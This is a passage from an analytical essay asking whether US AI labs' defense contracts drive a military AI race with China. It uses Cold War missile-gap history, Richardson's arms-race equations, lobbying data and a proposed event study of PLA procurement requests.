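In some quantitative tests of the military-industrial complex, contractors are also a weak explanation. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony found that senators' general ideology predicted their votes on a proposed missile defense system from 1968 to 1970 much better than the economic benefit to their home states did. Such results are evidence against a crude version of Eisenhower's warning, in which senators vote for weapons because their states get the contracts. They are weaker evidence about who proposes a weapon in the first place, or who tells senators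 what the enemy has. A senator with a missile factory in his state may also have become a hawk partly because his voters work there.

This evidence suggests that contractors amplified a threat that intelligence officers, rival services and politicians had already exaggerated. That is a smaller role than critics of the arms industry usually claim, but it was still harmful because it worsened the consequences for officials who tried to correct the mistake.

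### Ideas from below and orders from above

Companies can also drive an arms race by inventing the weapons. In *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988), Evangelista compared how the two superpowers developed nuclear weapons. He found that American ideas usually came from scientists in laboratories and engineers at contractors, who then looked for officers and politicians to back them. Soviet secrecy and central control discouraged this kind of initiative, so new Soviet weapons more often started with the leaders, after they had seen a foreign advance. The Soviet Union therefore usually followed the American lead.

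The Atlas fits the American half of this pattern. Lanphier told GBH that the missile was still mostly a study at Convair in 1954, when the president decided to invest more in it. The Soviet ICBM fits less well, because Moscow had worked on long-range rockets since the end of the Second World War and tested an ICBM successfully before Washington did.

The frontier labs take the American pattern further than Convair did, because they developed their models without a military customer and found one afterwards. Once the models existed, demand also came from above, as when the Pentagon insisted on terms that Anthropic did not want.

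China fits the Soviet pattern only in part. Xi's call for an "intelligentized" military came from the top, and PLA officers studied American projects and AlphaGo's victory closely, much as Evangelista would predict. The Soviets also had to steal or copy much of their computer technology, and *The Cold War Computer Arms Race* (Leese, 2023) finds Chinese industrial espionage "eerily" similar. But unlike Soviet commanders, the PLA can buy from hundreds of private companies, and it can now download Chinese language models such as those from DeepSeek, a commercial firm.

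If China still tends to react to American advances, the labs' critics have a stronger case, because American choices would then affect what the PLA does next. But China may be reacting more to the models themselves, as it did to Mythos, than to the contracts.

### Twelve times the lobbying

Today's AI suppliers are spending more on political influence. In July 2026 the Bulletin reported that nine AI firms with ties to the Pentagon's AI office had increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Campaign contributions from the firms and their employees to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy also rose by about 60% between 2022 and 2024.

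These sums are small for Washington, and the Bulletin calls them modest compared with what the five largest defense contractors spend. The twelvefold rise is also less striking because it started from so little. Anthropic and xAI did not exist ten years ago. Companies naturally lobby a customer more as they sell more to it, so the spending could be a result of the new business as well as a cause. The 60% figure compares only two election years.

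Personal connections may matter more than donations. Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in Pentagon suppliers. The under secretary of the Army used to work at Anduril, and the White House science adviser used to work at Scale AI. But these officials come from investment and defense technology firms, not frontier labs.

The same firms have argued hardest for changing how the Pentagon buys. In October 2024 Shyam Sankar of Palantir published *The Defense Reformation*, which presented China's rise as an undeclared emergency and called for faster purchasing and less regulation. Hegseth has since moved in that direction. Similar arguments were made in 1957, when J. Sterling Livingston of Harvard asked business leaders whether weapons buying had become a contest of Soviet enterprise against American bureaucracy, in a speech reproduced in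 *Soviet Progress vs. American Enterprise*. Around the same time, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax* praised competitive industry and attacked the Army's missile arsenal as a bureaucracy that stifled progress. A foreign threat makes such complaints much harder to refuse, though both may have been right about waste.

Investors have a growing stake in that threat. Venture capital for defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. Roberto González of San José State University, who wrote *War Virtually*, a book about the automation of conflict, compares the boom to the California Gold Rush. But he told the Bulletin that the money in this boom comes from taxpayers, and can keep growing as long as someone can convince them to enlarge the Pentagon's budget. His argument applies best to startups that have no large customer besides the Pentagon.

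### What a lab gains from the race story

Convair depended on the military far more than frontier labs do. Defense is a small part of the labs' known revenue, so if that income were their only interest in talk of a race with China, they would have little reason to exaggerate the race.

In a statement on the AI Now Institute's website, Heidy Khlaaf argues that the AI industry uses the supposed arms race to win favourable industrial policies, avoid scrutiny of whether military AI is safe, and gain government favours in return for unproven technology. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told the Bulletin that leading AI companies describe too much regulation as a danger to national security.

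In its 2025 submission on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI cited competition with China to justify asking for relief from state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted material, and government help with data centers and electricity. If a lab earned $100 million a year from the Pentagon and spent $50 billion a year on data centers (both numbers are invented), a policy that cut its data center costs by 1% would save it $500 million a year, five times its defense income.

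A lab can profit from the idea that the US is in an AI race with China even if defense sales are a tiny part of its business. It can also promote that idea without selling anything to the military. Anthropic, for example, still calls for tighter chip controls against China after losing its place as a Pentagon supplier. Ending the labs' contracts would therefore leave most of their motive for promoting the idea in place, though officials in Washington may be more receptive to a request for power plants from a lab that supplies classified networks.

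The companies and their staff also disagree about regulation more than Khlaaf's account suggests. The head of Google DeepMind has argued for a new agency to oversee frontier AI, and OpenAI employees are backing a political action committee that wants stronger rules. During the dispute over Anthropic, nearly 1,000 Google employees and about 100 from OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands. Opponents of stronger rules have had successes too. The White House had considered stricter reviews of new models, but the order Trump signed only asks companies to submit them voluntarily 30 days before release. David Sacks, a defense technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, revised the order before Trump signed it.

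An exaggerated estimate of Chinese AI could be harder to correct than the missile gap, because satellite photographs, which settled the missile gap, can't show how well a PLA headquarters uses DeepSeek. Officials will depend on expert advice, some of it from the labs, which have agreed to forecast AI risks for the Pentagon. During the missile gap, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the Air Force, tested their conclusions against attacks by 150 or 250 Soviet ICBMs and thought they were being cautious. They saw mainly Air Force estimates and did not know that other agencies expected only 50.

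Outsiders today can check part of the claim, because anyone can download DeepSeek's open models and compare them with American ones. No one outside the Soviet Union could do that with a Soviet ICBM in 1959. The comparison would not show what the PLA does with the models, but a military exercise open to foreign observers might.

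## How action and reaction could be detected

Critics of the labs' contracts think China does more military AI work when the United States does more. Testing this would require measuring how much more. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, began putting the idea into equations during the First World War. Researchers later spent decades looking for this reaction in American and Soviet military spending, with poor results. Some of their difficulties came from relying on annual budgets, and a study of the labs' contracts could avoid doing so.

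### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be American effort on military AI and *y* Chinese effort. In Richardson's model, they change over time at these rates:

d*x*/d*t* = *ay* − *mx* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *bx* − *ny* + *h*

Here *a* is how strongly the United States reacts to Chinese effort, and *b* is how strongly China reacts to American effort. Cost makes it harder for a country to add effort the more it already has, and *m* and *n* measure this drag for the United States and China. The countries' own motives are *g* for the United States and *h* for China. China's would include its aims over Taiwan and the PLA's wish to make up for weak officers.

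Effort settles when both rates are zero. China's level is then

*y* = (*mh* + *bg*) / (*mn* − *ab*)

as long as *mn* is greater than *ab*. If *ab* is greater, the reactions outrun the drag and both sides add effort faster and faster. Richardson thought this could lead to war, though in principle it could also lead to bankruptcy, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*.

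Suppose, with invented numbers, that *m* and *n* are both 1, that *g* and *h* both start at 10, and that the labs' contracts raise *g* to 11.

| Strength of reaction | China's level before | China's level after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 0.5 | 20 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.9 | 100 | 104.7 | 4.7 |
| *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The dispute over the contracts is therefore largely about the value of *b*. The critics' argument requires it to be well above zero. People who think China's programme would proceed regardless of American actions put it close to zero. Supporters who hope that American strength will persuade Beijing to give up the competition are assuming that it is negative. If *b* is −0.2 and *a* is 0.5, the same push lowers Chinese effort by about 0.2.

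The contracts may raise *g* by much less than 1, because the Pentagon would have had Maven and Palantir without the labs. But they could also raise *b*, if Beijing finds American effort more alarming once the most capable models are part of it. If *b* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while *g* stays at 10, China settles at about 22.9.

Chip controls could raise *h*, by making Beijing more hostile, and *n*, by making chips scarce. If *h* rises from 10 to 11 and *n* from 1 to 1.2, with both reactions at 0.5, China's military AI settles at about 16.8 instead of 20, even though China wants more of it.

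Even a strong reaction may be hard to see at first. If time in the first two rows of the table is measured in years, then two years after the push China has added about 0.3 in the weaker case and 0.65 in the stronger one. The final increases differ by a factor of seven, and most of that difference comes from later rounds, as each side responds to the other's responses. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to the equations, which makes them more realistic because armies need time to order and field systems.

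A more basic weakness of the model is that nobody knows exactly what its terms measure. Smith points out that the drag term could stand for the burden of spending, the speed at which a country adjusts its forces, or bureaucratic inertia. Effort on military AI has no natural unit either. Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", an assumption that presumably does not hold for Chinese planners.

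### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

During the Cold War, many critics of American nuclear policy believed that the Pentagon always overestimated Soviet forces, built too much in response, and so pushed Moscow to build more. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) checked the claim about overestimates by comparing 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers, made by defense secretaries between 1962 and 1971, with what the Soviet Union deployed.

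The middle of the forecast range was too high only twice, and the top of the range reached the true number only nine times. For ICBMs, the Soviets' average increase beyond what they had already started building was three times the middle forecast. The missile gap was a brief exception to a long run of underestimates. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic forces had been falling since about 1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* quotes Wohlstetter's conclusion that there can be no race "between parties moving in quite different directions".

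Wohlstetter also doubted that exaggerating a threat always leads to more arming. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had argued against a large missile defense system partly because the Soviet threat was too big for it to stop. A low estimate of the threat could also encourage spending by making an ambitious program look worthwhile. Wohlstetter agreed with other close observers that the superpowers' reactions to each other were "muffled, lagged and very complex".

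His evidence weakens the idea that American fear drove the competition much more than it weakens the idea that Moscow was reacting to Washington. In Richardson's equations, a country responds to the level of its rival's forces. The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1967 and then stopped adding them. The Soviet Union had about 200 in the mid-1960s, 570 roughly two years later, and eventually more than the Americans. A country trying to catch up would behave this way even while its rival's budget was falling.

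American officials may have guessed too low about the size of Soviet forces because they underestimated how Moscow would react to American ones. In 1965 McNamara saw no sign that Moscow wanted a force as large as America's. But Moscow might also have wanted a large force whatever Washington did, and comparing forecasts with outcomes can't show which explanation is right.

### Why the statistics showed so little

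Researchers who tested Richardson's model on military budgets usually found weak reactions or none. In *Arms Race Modeling*, Majeski and Jones (1981) studied twelve pairs of countries commonly described as racing. They tested whether one country's past spending helped to predict the other's, and found that the two series were independent in most pairs. In *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic*, Cusack and Ward (1981) found that an arms-race model poorly explained the three countries' budgets from 1949 to 1978. Domestic politics and the economy explained American and Soviet spending better.

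Smith's review of the field found limited evidence that any stable set of such equations describes how rivals arm. The closest case was India and Pakistan, whose budgets seemed to respond to each other from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers.

These results are a reason not to assume that *b* was large, but they do not show that it was zero. One problem was that outsiders had to rely on unreliable estimates of Soviet spending. After the CIA issued new figures, RAND's *Defense budget interactions revisited* (1977) re-estimated a model of American, Soviet and Chinese budgets. It tried two statistical techniques, and neither gave results that could help choose an American strategy. Cusack and Ward's findings also depended heavily on whose Soviet figures they used.

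Accurate figures would not always have helped. During the missile gap, American officials reacted to hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. In a test based on the true number, the United States would have appeared to be arming in response to almost no Soviet missiles. Secrecy could cause the same problem in a study of the labs, because Chinese planners may be reacting to an American programme they believe is much larger than the known contracts.

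Combining different weapons into one total can also hide a reaction. In the 1992 dissertation *A micro approach to mathematical arms race analysis*, Aboughoushe argued that an arms race consists of many smaller contests between particular weapons and the weapons meant to counter them. He found a strong but uneven interaction over ICBM warheads from 1960 to 1971, and an action-reaction race over submarine-launched warheads from 1972 to 1987. When he added up all strategic warheads, the interaction disappeared.

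This is some evidence that the Soviet ICBM build-up was connected to the American one. But Aboughoushe's ICBM series covers only twelve years, and he was testing his own new model. Smith warns that researchers have so many measures, periods and equations to choose from that they can keep searching until they confirm what they already believed.

Timing also makes reactions harder to detect. McGinnis and Williams (1989), in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*, found that American and Soviet policies fitted a model in which each government reacted to what it expected the other to do. A government that does this may act before its rival does. The two countries' spending also rose and fell in cycles of different lengths, so one could be cutting its budget while still responding to the other's earlier increase.

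Even a close match between two budgets doesn't prove that one caused the other. Smith notes that rapid growth on both sides could come from each country's own arms industry, or from a threat by a third country. Williams and McGinnis (1992), in *The Dimension of Superpower Rivalry*, go further and argue that separating internal causes from external ones is misleading if the same factors drive both governments. The arrival of ChatGPT could be such a factor, since it gave both the Pentagon and the PLA a reason to buy language models.

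### An event study of PLA purchases

Researchers could get a clearer answer from an event study, comparing what the PLA asked for before and after an American announcement with a known date. The most useful records would be requests for proposals, such as the roughly 9,000 from 2023 and 2024 that CSET collected. Decisions to buy show up in these requests before they show up in budgets, and the requests can be specific enough to distinguish a battle-planning tool from a drone.

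A researcher would sort the PLA's purchase requests into three groups: the kind of software the labs supply, AI they don't supply (such as submarine detection), and goods unrelated to AI (such as truck parts). The last group is a control, because it shows whether the PLA was buying more of everything.

Suppose requests for planning and analysis software rise from 100 in the six months before an announcement to 130 in the six months after, while non-AI requests, which serve as the control, rise from 400 to 440. Software requests have grown by 30% and the control by 10%, so software requests are about 18% higher than the 110 expected if they had grown at the same rate as the control.

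Some of that may reflect an older trend. If the software had already been outgrowing other purchases by 10% every six months, only about 7% can be attributed to the announcement. This correction matters because public notices of AI contracts rose by about 20% between 2023 and 2024, almost entirely before the labs began supplying the Pentagon.

Random variation limits what such a study could detect. CSET's collection averages about 375 requests a month, and chance alone would move that number by about 20, or 5%. A category with only ten requests a month would vary by about three, or 30%. A study could therefore detect a modest rise in AI requests overall, but only a large rise in a narrow category. The true variation is probably greater, since military units may publish requests in batches. Running the same comparison on dates when nothing relevant happened would show how often a similar jump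 appears by chance.

Choosing which announcement to study is harder than doing the arithmetic, because most of the labs' deals came within days or weeks of the strikes on Iran, a change in the chip controls or the arrival of Mythos. OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use in January 2024 is easier to isolate, but it gave the Pentagon nothing by itself. A researcher would therefore have to look for a rise that follows most of these announcements, not just one.

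Chinese planners may also have reacted before the contracts existed. By January 2024, Global Times was telling readers that the labs' refusals might not last. A PLA officer who believed this could have ordered planning software that spring, and an event study of the 2025 awards would then find no jump.

The study would measure the push from the contracts multiplied by China's reaction, not *b* alone, and only over the first year or two. That product is more useful than *b* for judging the labs, because if the push is tiny, the contracts have little effect even when China is very sensitive to American arming in general.

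### What each view predicts

Purchases are one of several signs that would help to separate the three views.

| Indicator | If the contracts feed a spiral | If American strength deters | If China runs its own course | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA requests before and after announcements, compared with non-AI purchases | AI requests jump, most of all for tools like those the labs supply | No jump, or a fall if Beijing decides that competing is hopeless | The earlier trend continues | Partly, if someone saves public requests in time |
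| Chinese budgets and deadlines | More money and earlier dates for AI projects | Little change, or cuts and delays if Beijing gives up | Money and dates follow existing plans and economic growth | Total budget and some project deadlines; not total AI spending |
| Internal military texts that name American firms | Officers cite the contracts as a reason to hurry | Officers cite them as a reason an attack might fail | Officers mention them rarely, or as technical examples | Newspapers and journals; not classified assessments |
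| Rules for PLA suppliers | New rules bring AI firms in faster soon after announcements | No clear prediction | Rules follow older policy and the supply of chips | Mostly, when the rules cover public tenders |
| Chinese conduct after an American pause or refusal | China slows down or offers limits of its own | China presses ahead and may try to exploit the gap | No change | Offers and statements; rarely the programmes themselves |

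Several of these signs would not distinguish deterrence from an independent Chinese programme. If the PLA keeps buying at the same rate after an American announcement, its leaders may be ambitious and already doing all they can, or they may not care what OpenAI sells. Purchases also can't show whether Beijing has become less willing to attack Taiwan.

Internal texts would reveal the most about motives. If an officer argued in a PLA journal that OpenAI's agreement was a reason to move a project from 2030 to 2029, that would be strong evidence for the critics, and stronger still if a matching request appeared soon afterwards. The officer's reasoning would also matter, because if the PLA was copying a useful tool, reassuring Beijing about American intentions would do little to slow it.

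China's total military budget is the easiest of these indicators to observe and probably the least useful. Gentilucci (2020), in *A causality analysis. Military expenditures and economic growth in USA and China*, argues that economic growth fully explains the rise in Chinese military spending from 1989 to 2018. By her figures, the military's share of the economy fell from 2.5% to 1.9% over that period and stayed near 2% in recent years. The near-perfect correlation she reports between military spending and GDP is weak evidence by itself, since any two quantities that grow for thirty years will tend to be correlated. But the steady share suggests that Beijing does not adjust its overall budget much in response to Washington.

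China could therefore react to the labs by shifting money within its military budget, from tanks to software, without changing the total. Even if the reaction did raise the total, the increase would be far too small to notice. The AI contracts with known prices in CSET's records come to about $268 million a year, and Gentilucci puts Chinese military spending in 2018 at about $239 billion, so doubling those contracts would add about 0.1%.

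The content of supplier rules would matter as much as their timing. Probasco and colleagues found signs that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips in 2023 and 2024, so a later rule requiring Chinese chips would point to the export controls as the cause. A rule that let software companies with no history of military work compete for command systems would fit the critics' account better, but only if it came soon after an American announcement and was not already part of military-civil fusion.

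### After a refusal or a pause

The most convincing sign of a spiral would be China holding back after the United States did, because a country that arms out of fear has less reason to arm when its rival holds back. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, disputes the idea that other countries will hold back if the United States does not modernize its nuclear forces. Wohlstetter thought a government might even be tempted to act because it expected its rival to do nothing.

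The refusals by Google and Anthropic were poor tests of whether China reacts to US restraint, because the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers. A fair test would need several labs to withdraw together, or the Pentagon to suspend some use of their models, long enough for Chinese planners to notice and believe the change was real.

Even then, a lack of Chinese restraint would be weak evidence unless it lasted. Cautious Chinese planners would wait to see whether the pause was real, and the PLA would still have projects under way. In Richardson's terms, *x* falls slowly after *g* falls, so China would keep reacting for some time to American systems already in use. If the PLA instead sped up its purchases of planning software soon after a real American pause, that would be good evidence for the view that weakness encourages Beijing.

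### ChatGPT, two wars and the chip controls

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, weeks before CSET's records begin, and DeepSeek's models spread through China in early 2025. Both would have led the PLA to ask for language models regardless of what the labs sold to the Pentagon. Researchers could compare the PLA's demand with that of Chinese hospitals, tax offices and other civilian agencies. If civilian demand for language models rose as fast as the PLA's, better technology is a more likely cause than the Pentagon's contracts. If the PLA's demand grew faster than civilian demand after each American contract, the critics' case would be stronger.

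The war in Ukraine has given every army reasons to buy drones, jammers and software for finding targets. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, judge that wars outside direct great-power conflict are likely to speed up competition in military AI, by testing new systems and spreading knowledge of them. They describe an exchange of such knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but make no claim about the size of the overall effect. A researcher could partly account for the war's influence by checking whether requests for drones and jammers rose at the same time as requests for office and planning software, which have less to do with the war.

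Iran is a harder case because the US military reportedly used Claude there. If PLA officers asked for planning software after watching the war, the war is a rival explanation for the increase, but it may also be how an earlier contract came to affect China. Removing every effect of the war would therefore remove part of the effect being studied, while leaving them all in would attribute to Claude whatever lessons the PLA drew from American missiles and aircraft. At best, a researcher could report both results as a range.

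Chip controls can hide a reaction as well as create the appearance of one. Requests might stay flat after a Pentagon announcement because alarmed officers could not get the chips for new projects. Requests for tools that run on ordinary chips would be better evidence, since a shortage of advanced chips would not limit them.

The PLA's 2027 goal also complicates detection, because units that have to show progress by then would probably buy more in 2025 and 2026, the same years the labs' contracts grew.

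### Records that stop in December 2024

No public collection of PLA requests can yet show whether China reacts to the labs' defense deals. CSET's records end less than two months after Meta and Anthropic announced their first such deals in November 2024. An officer who read about them that month would hardly have had time to define a need, find money and publish a request by the end of the year. If requests did not jump in those weeks, that is almost no evidence either way.

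The records are still a useful baseline because they show what the PLA wanted before the labs' main contracts. But the original documents are no longer online, so other researchers can't simply repeat the search and extend it. Probasco and colleagues urge continued monitoring of public sources. Anyone doing this would have to use the same definition of AI and selection method throughout, or a change in method could be mistaken for a change in the PLA.

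CSET's study may also have changed what the PLA publishes. In February 2026 the study drew attention to requests for sensitive tools, which gave the PLA good reason to publish fewer of them. If public AI requests fell after that date, Beijing might be showing restraint, or the PLA might have moved the requests to places foreigners can't see. Comparing them with requests for truck parts would not show which, since the PLA has no reason to hide those. A fall in public requests would be better evidence of restraint if Chinese software companies also reported losing military business.
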